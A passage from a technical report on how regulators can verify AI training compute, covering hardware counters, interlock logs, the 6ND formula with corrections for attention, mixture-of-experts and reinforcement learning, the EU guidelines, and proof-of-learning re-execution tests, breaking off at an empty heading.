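Coverage can be much lower than 90%. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of Nvidia's internal clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported utilisation through their software, and 80% of chip-hours had no utilisation figure. To estimate the total from that fifth, a verifier would have to multiply by five, assuming that the other teams' jobs were similar. That assumption is doubtful because teams that set up reporting may also take more care over efficiency.

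The result can also be biased by when MFU is measured. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, MFU was 21% during steady training but averaged 18% when the slow periods after restarts were included. Multiplying the steady rate by the full training time would overstate the total by about a sixth.

For these reasons, a count of captured events gives only a lower bound on all the work unless someone shows that the records are complete. A chip may have been working even if there is no record of it, so chips with a recorded count of 0.8 × 10^25 hardware operations may still have executed more than 10^25. A count of 1.2 × 10^25 is enough to establish that they did, provided that the records are authentic and the events were converted to operations correctly. If the conversion formula gives three times the true number, as it did for the mixture-of-experts job, the result may be far above the actual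 total.

### Adding up the work of many chips

A large run spreads its work over thousands of chips that exchange intermediate results. To find the compute behind a particular model, the verifier has to know which chips contributed to it and count each contribution only once. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe dedicated hardware that would do this. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving must pass through. The interlock would log the operations performed by its own chip and by every chip whose results had reached it.

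The procedure starts with a power cycle, which deletes any data left on the chip. The interlock then gives itself a new identification number and sets its count to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its entire log to the front of the data. The receiving interlock adds any chips that its own log doesn't yet list. If a chip is already listed, it keeps the higher count. Encryption between the interlocks prevents the operator from altering the log on the way.

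The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to A. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, the logs develop like this:

| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
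| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

Chip A's entries add up to 3,000, the correct total. If A then performs another 500 operations and sends more data to B, B replaces A's 2,000 with 2,500.

When data such as a finished model leaves the system, the interlock can issue a signed certificate that contains the log. Anyone who later combines two such outputs can see which chips appear in both certificates and count them only once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) adds that the devices could certify only that a model's training compute stayed below some limit, without the developer having to reveal the exact amount.

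Each log entry takes about 28 bytes, with 16 bytes for the chip's identification number, 12 bytes for its count and one bit to mark it as a chip. A million entries therefore take about 28 MB, which Petrie and Aarne round to 30 MB. They consider this insignificant beside the gigabytes that chips typically send one another, though it would add proportionally more to short messages. In very large clusters, some devices could summarise the counts for groups of chips.

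A record of every kernel would be far larger. Petrie and Aarne assume that each chip runs ten kernels per second and that each kernel takes 1 KB to describe, which gives 1 GB per second for 100,000 chips. Ten kernels per second looks low, because each H100 in the earlier example launches about 360 multiplications per second. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce 36 GB of records per second without compression.

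Moving data creates two further problems. The first is that a chip may keep working while it sends a long result, so the log at the front of the data could be out of date by the time the end is sent. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock add an allowance for this extra work in advance and stop the transmission if the chip exceeded it. The second is that an operator could train a model halfway, export it from the system and bring it back as "new data" with no history, which they call FLOP laundering. The interlock could record a hash of all incoming data, a short code calculated from the data that identifies it. An auditor would later check that the data with that hash came from people and not from an unrecorded computation.

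Alternatively, the interlock could accept outside data only after a delay. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the system stops each run at 10^26 FLOP and holds outside data for three months. An operator would then need about ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Laundering would still be possible, but it could be too slow to be worthwhile.

The resulting total includes every operation that could have influenced the data, whether or not it improved the model, so it may be higher than the legal total. It may also leave out work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning text. The Commission would count those attempts if the developer generated them to select the best.

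The scheme's larger limitation is that it only combines counts. Petrie and Aarne assume that each interlock already has an accurate count for its own chip, from performance counters, kernel code, power use or some other source. Any error in those counts carries through to the certificate.

### Recording the model instead of the operations

An earlier proposal, in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), was to occasionally record the parameters held in the chip's memory instead of counting operations on the chip. At random moments, the firmware (the low-level software built into the chip) would pause the chip, copy the parameters to the operator's storage and calculate their hash. The chip would store the hash or send a signed copy to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false parameters just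 before each recording.

An inspector who finds a hash of a model's parameters in a chip's log would ask the operator for the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model that led to those parameters, and would check this account partly by re-running the training. The inspector would calculate the number of operations from the account, since the hash does not reveal it. The operator would therefore have to explain a run that it might otherwise have hidden.

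Inspectors would not need to visit every chip. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s uses some of them for a run of about 10^25 FLOP that lasts 30 days. Even at full speed, the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip records its parameters once every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips involved will have at least one recording after 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. The number of chips to inspect, s, for a 90% chance of finding at least one recording follows from

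1 − (1 − 0.036)^s = 0.9

This gives about 63 chips a month, in line with the 771 a year in Shavit's table. However, a recording made before a run reaches the threshold does not prove that the run crossed it, because the operator could have stopped at that point. With a threshold of 10^25, Shavit's guarantee therefore applies only to runs of at least 2 × 10^25.

Shavit also noted that even better firmware would have no straightforward way to tell which jobs it should log, because data centres use the same chips for other work, such as climate modelling. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agreed to have monitored.

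### What the verifier has to trust

To rely on a count, the verifier has to trust that the chip records its activity correctly, that the firmware reports it correctly, that the readings reach the verifier unaltered, and that the log is complete.

Trust in the chip is hardest to establish between states. Of the six ways to verify an agreement that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they think features built into the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. A government might reasonably doubt a counter on a chip designed by a company in a rival country.

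Manufacturers can protect firmware by making the chip accept only versions with their digital signature. This stops ordinary tampering, but Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that a forged version passes. Shavit accepted that an operator with unlimited physical access could defeat such protections. He proposed inspecting chips for damage, since most such attacks leave marks that would be almost impossible to hide.

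On ordinary systems, counter readings are vulnerable between the chip and the verifier. Nvidia's *Manage Performance Counters Reference* explains that administrators decide who can read the counters, and in a data centre the administrator works for the operator. The readings also pass through software that the operator runs, so the operator could change them before the verifier receives them.

Attestation is a partial remedy. The chip uses a secret key stored in its hardware to sign a statement about its identity and configuration, which the verifier can check remotely. Nvidia's chips offer this as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. On the H100, however, Nvidia disables all performance counters when confidential computing is fully active, because someone could use them to infer what the chip is processing. A separate mode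 for developers keeps the profiling tools available, and ACM Queue reports that the attestation statement shows when this mode is on. A verifier could therefore confirm that the counters were available, but this alone would not show that the reported readings were genuine.

To check that the count is complete, the verifier needs a list of all the chips, an unbroken series of readings from each, and an explanation for every period when a chip was off or under repair. Numbering the records would reveal deletions, as long as the operator could not renumber them. These records would not reveal chips that the operator had hidden and left off the list.

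Some of the necessary technology is already in use in 2026. Pedersen and colleagues report that their method has monitored large groups of Nvidia chips, including 6,144 chips during a month of training, without changes to the training code. Confidential computing is also well beyond the experimental stage. Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* cover the H100 generation and the B200, and in Nvidia's own tests on the B300, confidential computing barely slowed a language model that was answering requests.

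The dedicated devices were much less advanced when their designers described them in April 2025. Petrie and Aarne mentioned one existing prototype, which measured power rather than counting operations. Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around both on-chip and external devices until research and infrastructure had progressed substantially. A cooperative operator can therefore already supply detailed counts, but a verifier who suspects the operator of cheating would need other evidence before relying on those counts.

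## How can compute be calculated from a declared model and training plan?

The amount of arithmetic in a training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text it processes. If the developer declares both, anyone can estimate the compute without access to the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that process each token, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

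6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This equals the training budget that Meta gave in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The match is only weak evidence that the figure is right, because Meta's engineers may have used the same formula.

### Why six operations?

Most of a language model's parameters belong to layers that multiply a list of input numbers by a table of parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one parameter for every pairing of an input with an output, or a million in all. To process one token, the chip multiplies each input by its 1,000 parameters and adds up the products for each output. That takes about a million multiplications and a million additions, so the forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

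The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass because, as Epoch AI explains, the software calculates two results for each layer. The first is how the loss would change with each parameter, which is used to adjust the parameter. The second is how the loss would change with each of the layer's inputs, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each result takes a matrix multiplication about as large as the one in the forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter for each token. The two passes together therefore take 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter for each token.

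This approximation goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), used the same reasoning to tabulate the compute of the models it compared. The approximation leaves out some small items, such as the adjustment of the parameters at the end of each training step, which happens once per step, while the 6 operations happen for every token in the batch.

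The formula also slightly overcounts, because some parameters are looked up rather than used in arithmetic. A language model looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 405B has 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 16,384 numbers for each, so its table has about 2.1 billion entries, or 0.5% of the model's parameters. The share can be much larger in small models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of AI models, works through the example of the original 2017 Transformer, where such tables made up about 29% of the 213 million parameters.

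A more serious mistake is to confuse D with the size of the dataset. In one example from the European Commission's guidelines, a developer trains a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 164 passes through a dataset of 61 billion tokens. D is therefore about 10 trillion tokens, and the compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset instead would give less than 10^21 FLOP, far below the 10^23 that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

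### The cost of attention

Attention relates each token to earlier ones, so the compute it needs grows with the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *CWM* (2025), the technical paper for a code-writing model, derives this compute from two matrix multiplications in each layer. One calculates a score for every pair of tokens, and the other uses the scores to combine information from the tokens.

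Let S be the number of tokens in a sequence, d the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and L the number of layers. Each of the two multiplications takes 2S²d operations in the forward pass and 4S²d in the backward pass, which makes 12S²d for both. A language model may look only at earlier tokens, so it needs about half of the pairs, and the cost falls to 6S²d. Dividing by S gives 6Sd per token in each layer, or 6SdL across all layers. The fuller formula is

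C ≈ (6N + 6SdL) × D

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At the two sequence lengths Meta mainly used, the operations per token are:

| Sequence length | Parameters (6N) | Attention (6SdL) | Attention as a share of 6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 2.43 × 10^12 | 0.10 × 10^12 | 4% |
| 131,072 tokens | 2.43 × 10^12 | 1.62 × 10^12 | 67% |

According to Erben and colleagues, about 5% of the training involved the longer texts. If that means 5% of the tokens, attention adds 7.3% on average and the total is about 4.07 × 10^25 FLOP. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula's 3.8 × 10^25 is about 6% too low. The longer texts account for nearly half of that shortfall.

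Part of this result depends on which pairs of tokens are counted. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) counts every pair, including those the model is not allowed to use. On that count, attention would add almost 15% to the short formula's result, and Llama's total would be about 4.35 × 10^25. Whether the chips perform the extra work depends on the kernel, so a detailed declaration should state which pairs it counts.

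A simple ratio shows when attention matters. In a standard design, N is about 12 × L × d², and dividing 6SdL by 6N then leaves

attention operations ÷ other operations ≈ S ÷ 12d

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* left attention out of its compute estimate because its models were much wider than one-twelfth of the sequence length. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* states that attention typically used less than 10% of total compute for GPT-3 and the models compared with it. At Llama's width, attention would use as much compute as everything else combined at a sequence length of about 197,000 tokens.

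Larger models are usually wider, which makes the short formula more accurate at any given sequence length. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that if developers enlarge a model without changing its proportions, the relative amount of compute used by attention falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of N, so making the model eight times larger halves it. But doubling the sequence length cancels this reduction, and developers who want models that can work with whole books or large programs have good reason to train on longer texts.

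Erben and colleagues recommend using the short formula for each phase of training in most cases, and a more detailed one if developers begin to train mainly on sequences longer than 100,000 tokens. That seems right, because if Meta had trained Llama only on sequences of 131,072 tokens, the run would have taken about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the short formula would have left out 40% of it.

### Models that do not use each parameter once

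In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of the expert networks. N must include only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters. Suppose a model has 5 billion parameters that every token uses and 128 experts of 3 billion parameters each. The model has 389 billion parameters in total, but if the router sends each token to four experts, N is 5 + (4 × 3) = 17 billion.

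*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates the compute of a real model of this kind. Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 17 trillion tokens:

| Parameters used for N | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total | 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

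Using the total would overstate the model's training compute by a factor of about 31. The model's compute is well below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the overstated figure would be higher than the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Estimates for mixture-of-experts models need to account for attention more carefully, because attention compute depends on width, depth and sequence length and does not fall when fewer experts are active. If a model had Llama's width and depth but a tenth as many active parameters, attention at 8,192 tokens would add about 42% to the short formula's estimate instead of 4%.

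When chips skip multiplications by zero, Erben and colleagues would count only the operations on non-zero parameters when calculating compute. With hardware counters, it is unclear whether the skipped multiplications are included.

Fine-tuning often changes only some of a model's parameters and keeps the others fixed, or frozen. A frozen parameter still takes 2 operations in the forward pass and 2 to carry the calculation back to earlier layers, but it avoids the 2 that would determine its own adjustment. The formula that Erben and colleagues give is

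C ≈ (2 × trained parameters + 4 × all parameters) × D

"Active" parameters here are the ones being trained, not the ones in the experts that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. If a developer trains 1% of a model's parameters, the run still takes about 67% as many operations as full training. The saving is larger if all the trained parameters are in the last layers, because the backward pass can stop when it reaches the frozen ones.

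Other models use the same parameter many times. An image model may slide a small filter across a picture and apply it at every position. Epoch AI describes a layer with 16 filters that each have 5 × 5 × 5 parameters, or 2,000 parameters in total. With an image of 400 × 400 pixels, the layer applies its filters at 200 × 200 positions, so the forward pass takes

2 × 2,000 × 40,000 = 1.6 × 10^8 FLOP

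Doubling the parameter count would give only 4,000. Epoch AI therefore suggests counting connections, which means counting a parameter once for each place the model applies it. The same correction would apply to a language model that passed each token through the same layers twice.

These detailed calculations are easy to get wrong. Epoch AI's worked example for this layer gives about 10^12 FLOP, which is 6,400 times too high, because it uses the image's dimensions where the formula calls for the filter's. Errors like this are a good reason to ask developers for their formulas as well as their totals.

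### Reinforcement learning

The short formula assumes that every token goes through both a forward and a backward pass. In reinforcement learning, each token the model generates costs only the forward pass, or about 2N, and the developer may then train on all of the answers or only some of them. If G is the number of tokens generated and T the number trained on,

C ≈ (2 × N × G) + (6 × N × T)

Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens, and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 1.5 × 10^23, for a total of 3.5 × 10^23. Applying 6ND to the training tokens alone would miss more than half of the total, while applying it to all the generated tokens would give 6 × 10^23, or 71% too much.

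Another model that scores the answers adds 2 operations per active parameter for each token it reads. In the example, a reference model of the same size that reads the 250 billion training tokens would add 0.5 × 10^23 operations. If the developer trains on the same answers several times, T has to include each repetition. Long answers also increase the compute used for attention, which is about 2SdL operations per token in the forward pass. The applicable rule determines which of these operations count toward a legal total.

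Reinforcement learning is harder to plan than pre-training because the developer does not know in advance how long the model's answers will be. A model that learns to reason for longer will use more compute on the same number of questions. If the average answer is twice as long as planned, both G and T double. Erben and colleagues list reasoning-focused training among the unsolved problems of measurement, and say they have limited insight into how developers carry it out.

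### From the plan to the chips

The formulas above give model operations. To predict how many operations the chips will execute, a verifier also needs the execution plan, which specifies the batch size, the number of steps, which activations to recompute and how to divide the work among the chips.

The number of training tokens, D, is the number of tokens per batch multiplied by the number of steps. The original Transformer trained for 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens per batch, so it processed 7.5 billion tokens. Epoch AI adds up the operations in each layer and gets about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Multiplying by three to include the backward pass, and then by the number of tokens, gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with batches of 16 million tokens, would require 975,000 steps of about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP each by the short formula, 6ND.

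The recomputation policy can make the largest difference. Full recomputation adds about a third to the operations. Developers can instead recompute only the parts of attention that take up the most memory, which adds far less. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* introduces this selective method and gives the ratio of hardware to model operations as about 1 + S/6d, which would be 1.08 for Llama's width at 8,192 tokens. This appears too high. By the paper's count, the method adds 4S²d operations per layer for each sequence, while the main part of the training work takes 72Sd². Dividing the first by the second gives S/18d, so the ratio would be about 1.03.

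The parallel layout describes how the chips share the work. The developer can give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different part of each batch, assign different layers to different chips, or split the matrices within a layer. None of these choices changes the number of model operations. *OCCAM* (2026), a paper on models of single biological cells, likewise notes that using more chips can change the training time but not the operation count in its estimates.

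The layout does determine how many operations to expect on each chip. If 16,384 chips shared the Llama-sized step equally, each would perform about 2.4 × 10^15 model operations per step. Splitting a matrix across chips can also increase padding. With the 160-column tiles from the earlier example, a matrix with 16,384 columns needs 103 tiles and 0.6% extra work. If eight chips split that matrix into 2,048 columns each, every chip needs 13 tiles and does 1.6% extra work.

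The plan doesn't include breakdowns, so the developer can only use previous runs to estimate an allowance for repeated steps. The table below shows the expected hardware operations for a run with Llama's dimensions and 15.6 trillion tokens, all in sequences of 8,192 tokens. The fuller formula gives about 3.95 × 10^25 model operations. The 2% for padding and 1% for repeated steps are assumptions for illustration.

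| Recomputation policy | Hardware ÷ model operations, before padding and repeats | Expected hardware operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Selective | about 1.03 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Full | about 1.33 | 5.4 × 10^25 |

A verifier who knew only N and D would not know which of these figures to expect from the chips' counters.

### The method in the EU guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines let providers estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of full passes during training (each a forward and a backward pass together) by the number of operations in each full pass. For some large dense language models (which use all their parameters for every token), the guidelines accept the approximation 6 × P × D, where P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

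The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute, as the worked examples in the annex show. Training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while training one with only 600 million parameters on 36 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the smaller model exceeds the 10^23 FLOP criterion for general-purpose models.

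The guidelines are less helpful for newer training methods. The general formula multiplies the number of forward passes by the compute for a full pass (forward and backward), which is correct only if a backward pass follows each forward pass. In reinforcement learning, a provider that applied the formula literally to every generated token would count three times the compute that generation actually used. Elsewhere, the guidelines refer to counting the forward passes used to generate private synthetic data, so the sensible reading is to count generation separately, at about 2N FLOP per token.

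The condition for using the short formula also seems to be wrong. A footnote requires the number of parameters to be significantly larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input. But *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which the footnote cites, compares that twelfth with the model's width. Practically every modern language model would meet the footnote's condition. Llama's 405 billion parameters would easily meet it even at a sequence length of 2 million tokens, where a twelfth is about 170,000 and attention would take about ten times as many operations as everything else.

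Omitting attention operations matters only for unusually long training sequences, because Llama's omitted operations fall well within the Commission's 30% margin. For a model of the same design, they would fill that margin at an average sequence length of about 59,000 tokens, where S/12d reaches 0.3.

### An estimate before training starts

The main advantage of this method is that a developer can calculate the compute before the run begins. A company that plans to train a dense model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens can use the short formula to calculate that it will cross the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through. It can also work out how to stay below the threshold, for example by using a smaller model or less data.

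A developer can also forecast compute from its hardware, but it has to guess how efficiently the chips will run. For this reason, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information about a model. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the hardware method instead, partly because hardware figures reveal less about how a company builds its models. The two positions are compatible because Epoch AI is looking for the best estimate it can make from public information, whereas a regulator has to decide what information to require.

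To check the calculation, the verifier needs considerably more than N and D:

| Declared input | Why the calculation needs it | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total and active parameters, number of experts | Sets N | The model's design and roughly what it costs to run |
| Tokens in each phase, including repeats | Sets D | How the developer balances model size against data |
| Layers, width and sequence lengths | Sets the cost of attention | Details of the architecture and how the model learns to handle long texts |
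| Frozen and reused parameters | Corrects the factor of 6 | Fine-tuning methods |
| Tokens generated, tokens trained on and scoring models | Sets the cost of reinforcement learning | How the developer trains the model to reason |
| Batch size, steps, recomputation and parallel layout | Predicts hardware operations | How the developer makes large runs efficient |

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers may regard the architecture and dataset size as trade secrets. This concern is reasonable because choosing a good combination of model size, data and sparsity can take many expensive experiments, and a competitor who saw the result could skip some of them. The number of active parameters, N, is also commercially useful. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, so a competitor could use N to estimate the developer's running costs.

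Erben and colleagues would like developers to supply a formula for each phase and link each formula to supporting documents, including diagrams of how data moves between phases and statistics on sequence lengths. Regulators could then check each assumption separately, rather than having to trust a single total.

Outsiders' estimates of training compute are less certain when developers withhold details. Epoch AI attaches 90% confidence ranges to the figures in its database. The range is a factor of three in either direction when a developer has reported the relevant details, but a factor of 31 when Epoch AI has to guess basic inputs such as training time and hardware, as it did for GPT-4. With the wider range, an estimate of 10^25 FLOP spans about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26, which is too wide to show which side of the EU threshold a model falls on.

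With full disclosure, a careful calculation for a conventional model can be accurate to within several per cent, but only for the developer's declared plan. Any false input makes the result wrong. If the router in the earlier mixture-of-experts example sends each token to eight experts instead of the declared four, N is 29 billion instead of 17 billion, and the true compute is about 70% higher than the calculated figure. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal this, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the chips carried out the declared plan.

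## How can a verifier check that the declared plan was followed?

A verifier can check a training run by repeating parts of the calculation. Suppose the operator saved the model's parameters after 40,000 steps and again after 41,000. A verifier with the same data and code can start from the first saved state, train for 1,000 steps and see whether the result matches the second. This is called re-execution, and the work between two saved states is called a segment. Operators of large runs already save such states.

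Repeating every segment would take as much compute as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government doing this would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined. The verifier therefore repeats only a random sample of segments.

The operator commits to its account of the run by giving the verifier hashes of the saved states, the data and the code. It must do this before it learns which segments are in the sample, because otherwise it could rewrite its records for those segments. The verifier then draws the segments, and the operator hands over the files for them. The verifier checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training on hardware it trusts and compares the results.

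### How many segments to repeat

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier repeats k of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Here 1 − f is the chance that one randomly chosen segment is genuine, and (1 − f)^k is the chance that all k are. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance of finding at least one in 60 samples is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The formula assumes that rerunning a false segment always exposes it.

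The number of samples the verifier needs hardly depends on the length of the run, but it depends heavily on how much of the record is false. For the same 95% chance of sampling at least one false segment, the verifier needs 14 samples if 20% of the segments are false and 299 if only 1% are.

The compute needed to repeat segments of the run also depends on how often the operator saves the model. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 975,000 steps of 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP each. With a saved state every 1,000 steps, repeating 60 segments takes about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 6% of the run. Saving every 100 steps cuts this to 0.6% but produces 9,750 saved states. At two bytes per parameter, each state takes up 810 GB, for a total of about 7.9 million GB. The verifier would also need the optimiser's data, a running record of earlier adjustments, because training can't resume properly without it.

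Sampling works well against an operator who under-reports throughout the run. If the hypothetical operator who claims that Llama trained on 4 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion submits evenly spaced saved states from the real run, each segment contains almost four times the declared training, and a single sample would probably expose the lie. Sampling is much weaker when only one segment is false. If there are 975 segments, 60 samples have only about a 6% chance of finding it. To catch that, the verifier needs tests that take less compute, so that it can apply them to every segment.

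### Proof-of-learning and inexact results

Re-running training began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final parameters but not the history that produced them, so *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) has the trainer record the parameters at regular intervals, and the settings and data used at each step. If training began from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Without this requirement, an operator subject to a compute limit could present a heavily trained model as its starting point and declare only the last stretch of work.

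The verifier in this scheme reruns the segments in which the parameters changed most, rather than a random selection, because honest training usually makes small changes and a forger's errors should be easiest to detect in large ones.

Even an honest repeat of a training run rarely gives exactly the same parameters. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. If each result is rounded to four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and the order can differ between chips or between runs on the same chip. Each training step builds on the last, so the differences grow.

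Jia and colleagues measured this growth on ResNet-20, a small image classifier. They expressed the difference between the original and repeated parameters as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The difference was about 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time and 0.955 when they repeated the whole run, so the full repeat ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the whole-run difference only to 0.569, while slowing training and lowering accuracy by more than one percentage point.

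A verifier must therefore work in short segments and accept results within some tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the differences between honest repeats but small enough to exclude false records. Longer segments require a looser tolerance, which makes deception easier.

### Tying the record to one dataset

Proof-of-learning guards against people who want credit for a model without doing the work. An operator evading a compute limit, by contrast, has done more work than it admits, and may be willing to put substantial resources into a convincing false record. Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data for this stronger opponent. It requires that the declared training actually lead from each saved state to the next, and that finding a different dataset that would lead to the same model be infeasible.

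The operator could otherwise exploit its freedom to choose the starting parameters and the order of the data. Jia and colleagues used a statistical test to check that the starting parameters looked random, but other researchers found ways around it. Choi and colleagues instead make both choices depend on the data. The operator hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number of its own and hashes the result:

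seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items and r is the operator's number. Publicly known random-number generators turn the seed into the starting parameters and the training order. Changing one character in a document completely changes both, so the operator can't adjust the data to steer training towards a chosen result. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

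To check that training followed this order, Choi and colleagues rely on a model briefly memorizing the data it has just trained on. They measure memorization by subtracting the model's loss on a passage from its average loss on held-out text, which it never trained on. This score rises when the model trains on the passage, then gradually falls. The scores for the passages declared for a segment should therefore, on average, rise most sharply in the model state saved at the end of that segment.

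The verifier can use the same effect to limit how much of the declared data the operator could have skipped. It first finds a threshold such that 10% of the held-out text shows a smaller rise in memorization. The model didn't train on skipped data either, so about 10% of that data should also fall below the threshold. If only 2% of all the declared data does, the operator can have skipped at most 2 ÷ 10 = 20% of it.

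These tests use little enough compute to run on every segment. Each runs only forward passes on about 1% of the data, which takes a third of the compute of training on that data. The procedure needs four sets of tests, so they use 4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting re-execution.

### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved the model every 1,000 steps over 18,000 steps, giving 18 segments, and then created several kinds of false record:

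| False record | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Parts of two runs presented as one | The parameters jumped at the join, and memory of earlier data stopped there |
| Artificial saved states blended from two real ones | The states showed no memory of the declared data, even when the test used only 1% of it |
| Undeclared data added to one segment | The memory test found nothing, but the parameters changed unusually far and re-execution gave a different result |
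| 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data skipped | The memory test distinguished these cases from honest training |

Undeclared data matters most for a compute limit, but the memory test misses it because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. In their experiment, Choi and colleagues enlarged a single segment by either 50% with web text or 5% with computer code. They acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest addition confined to a few segments. This weakness is tolerable for estimating compute, because adding 50% to one of 18 segments raises the total by less than 3%, well within the European Commission's 30% margin. A false record that halved the declared compute would need much larger discrepancies.

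The short formula gives about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP for this run, almost 6 million times less than for Llama 3.1 405B. Choi and colleagues found that the memory effect was stronger in larger models, but their main comparison only went up to a billion parameters. The effect also weakened towards the end of training. They present the tests as a first proposal and do not prove that all other attacks would fail.

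### Better tolerances and links to the hardware

Much of the later work tries to separate honest variation from cheating more precisely. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the backward pass's calculations of how the loss would change with each parameter, because later processing can make a false gradient harder to see in the parameters. It sets the tolerance by repeating honest training on ten GPUs and measuring how much the gradients normally vary.

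Their method detected every shortcut they tested, including skipped data, outdated gradients and lower-precision arithmetic. In their tests, an attacker who knew the tolerance and kept all changes within it never altered the model's behaviour as intended, but the same kind of attack defeated each of three earlier methods in at least one setting. Verification added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial work of setting the tolerance.

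Honest training still failed the test occasionally. The highest false rejection rate was below 0.5% with fixed settings and 1.1% when settings or hardware varied. If each honest segment had a 0.5% chance of failing, an audit of 60 segments would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.995^60) of at least one false alarm. A verifier should therefore repeat a failed segment several times before drawing conclusions.

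Su and colleagues were concerned with commercial fine-tuning, where a customer pays another company to train a model and that company profits by doing less work. Their results therefore support the claim that re-execution can detect skipped work more strongly than the claim that it can detect a hidden frontier run.

Re-execution also has to connect the declared record to the chips under inspection, because a consistent record could describe a real run that took place elsewhere or at another time. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the repeated training to reproduce values that the chips or network monitors recorded during the original run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes getting such evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster.

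### Reinforcement learning and generated data

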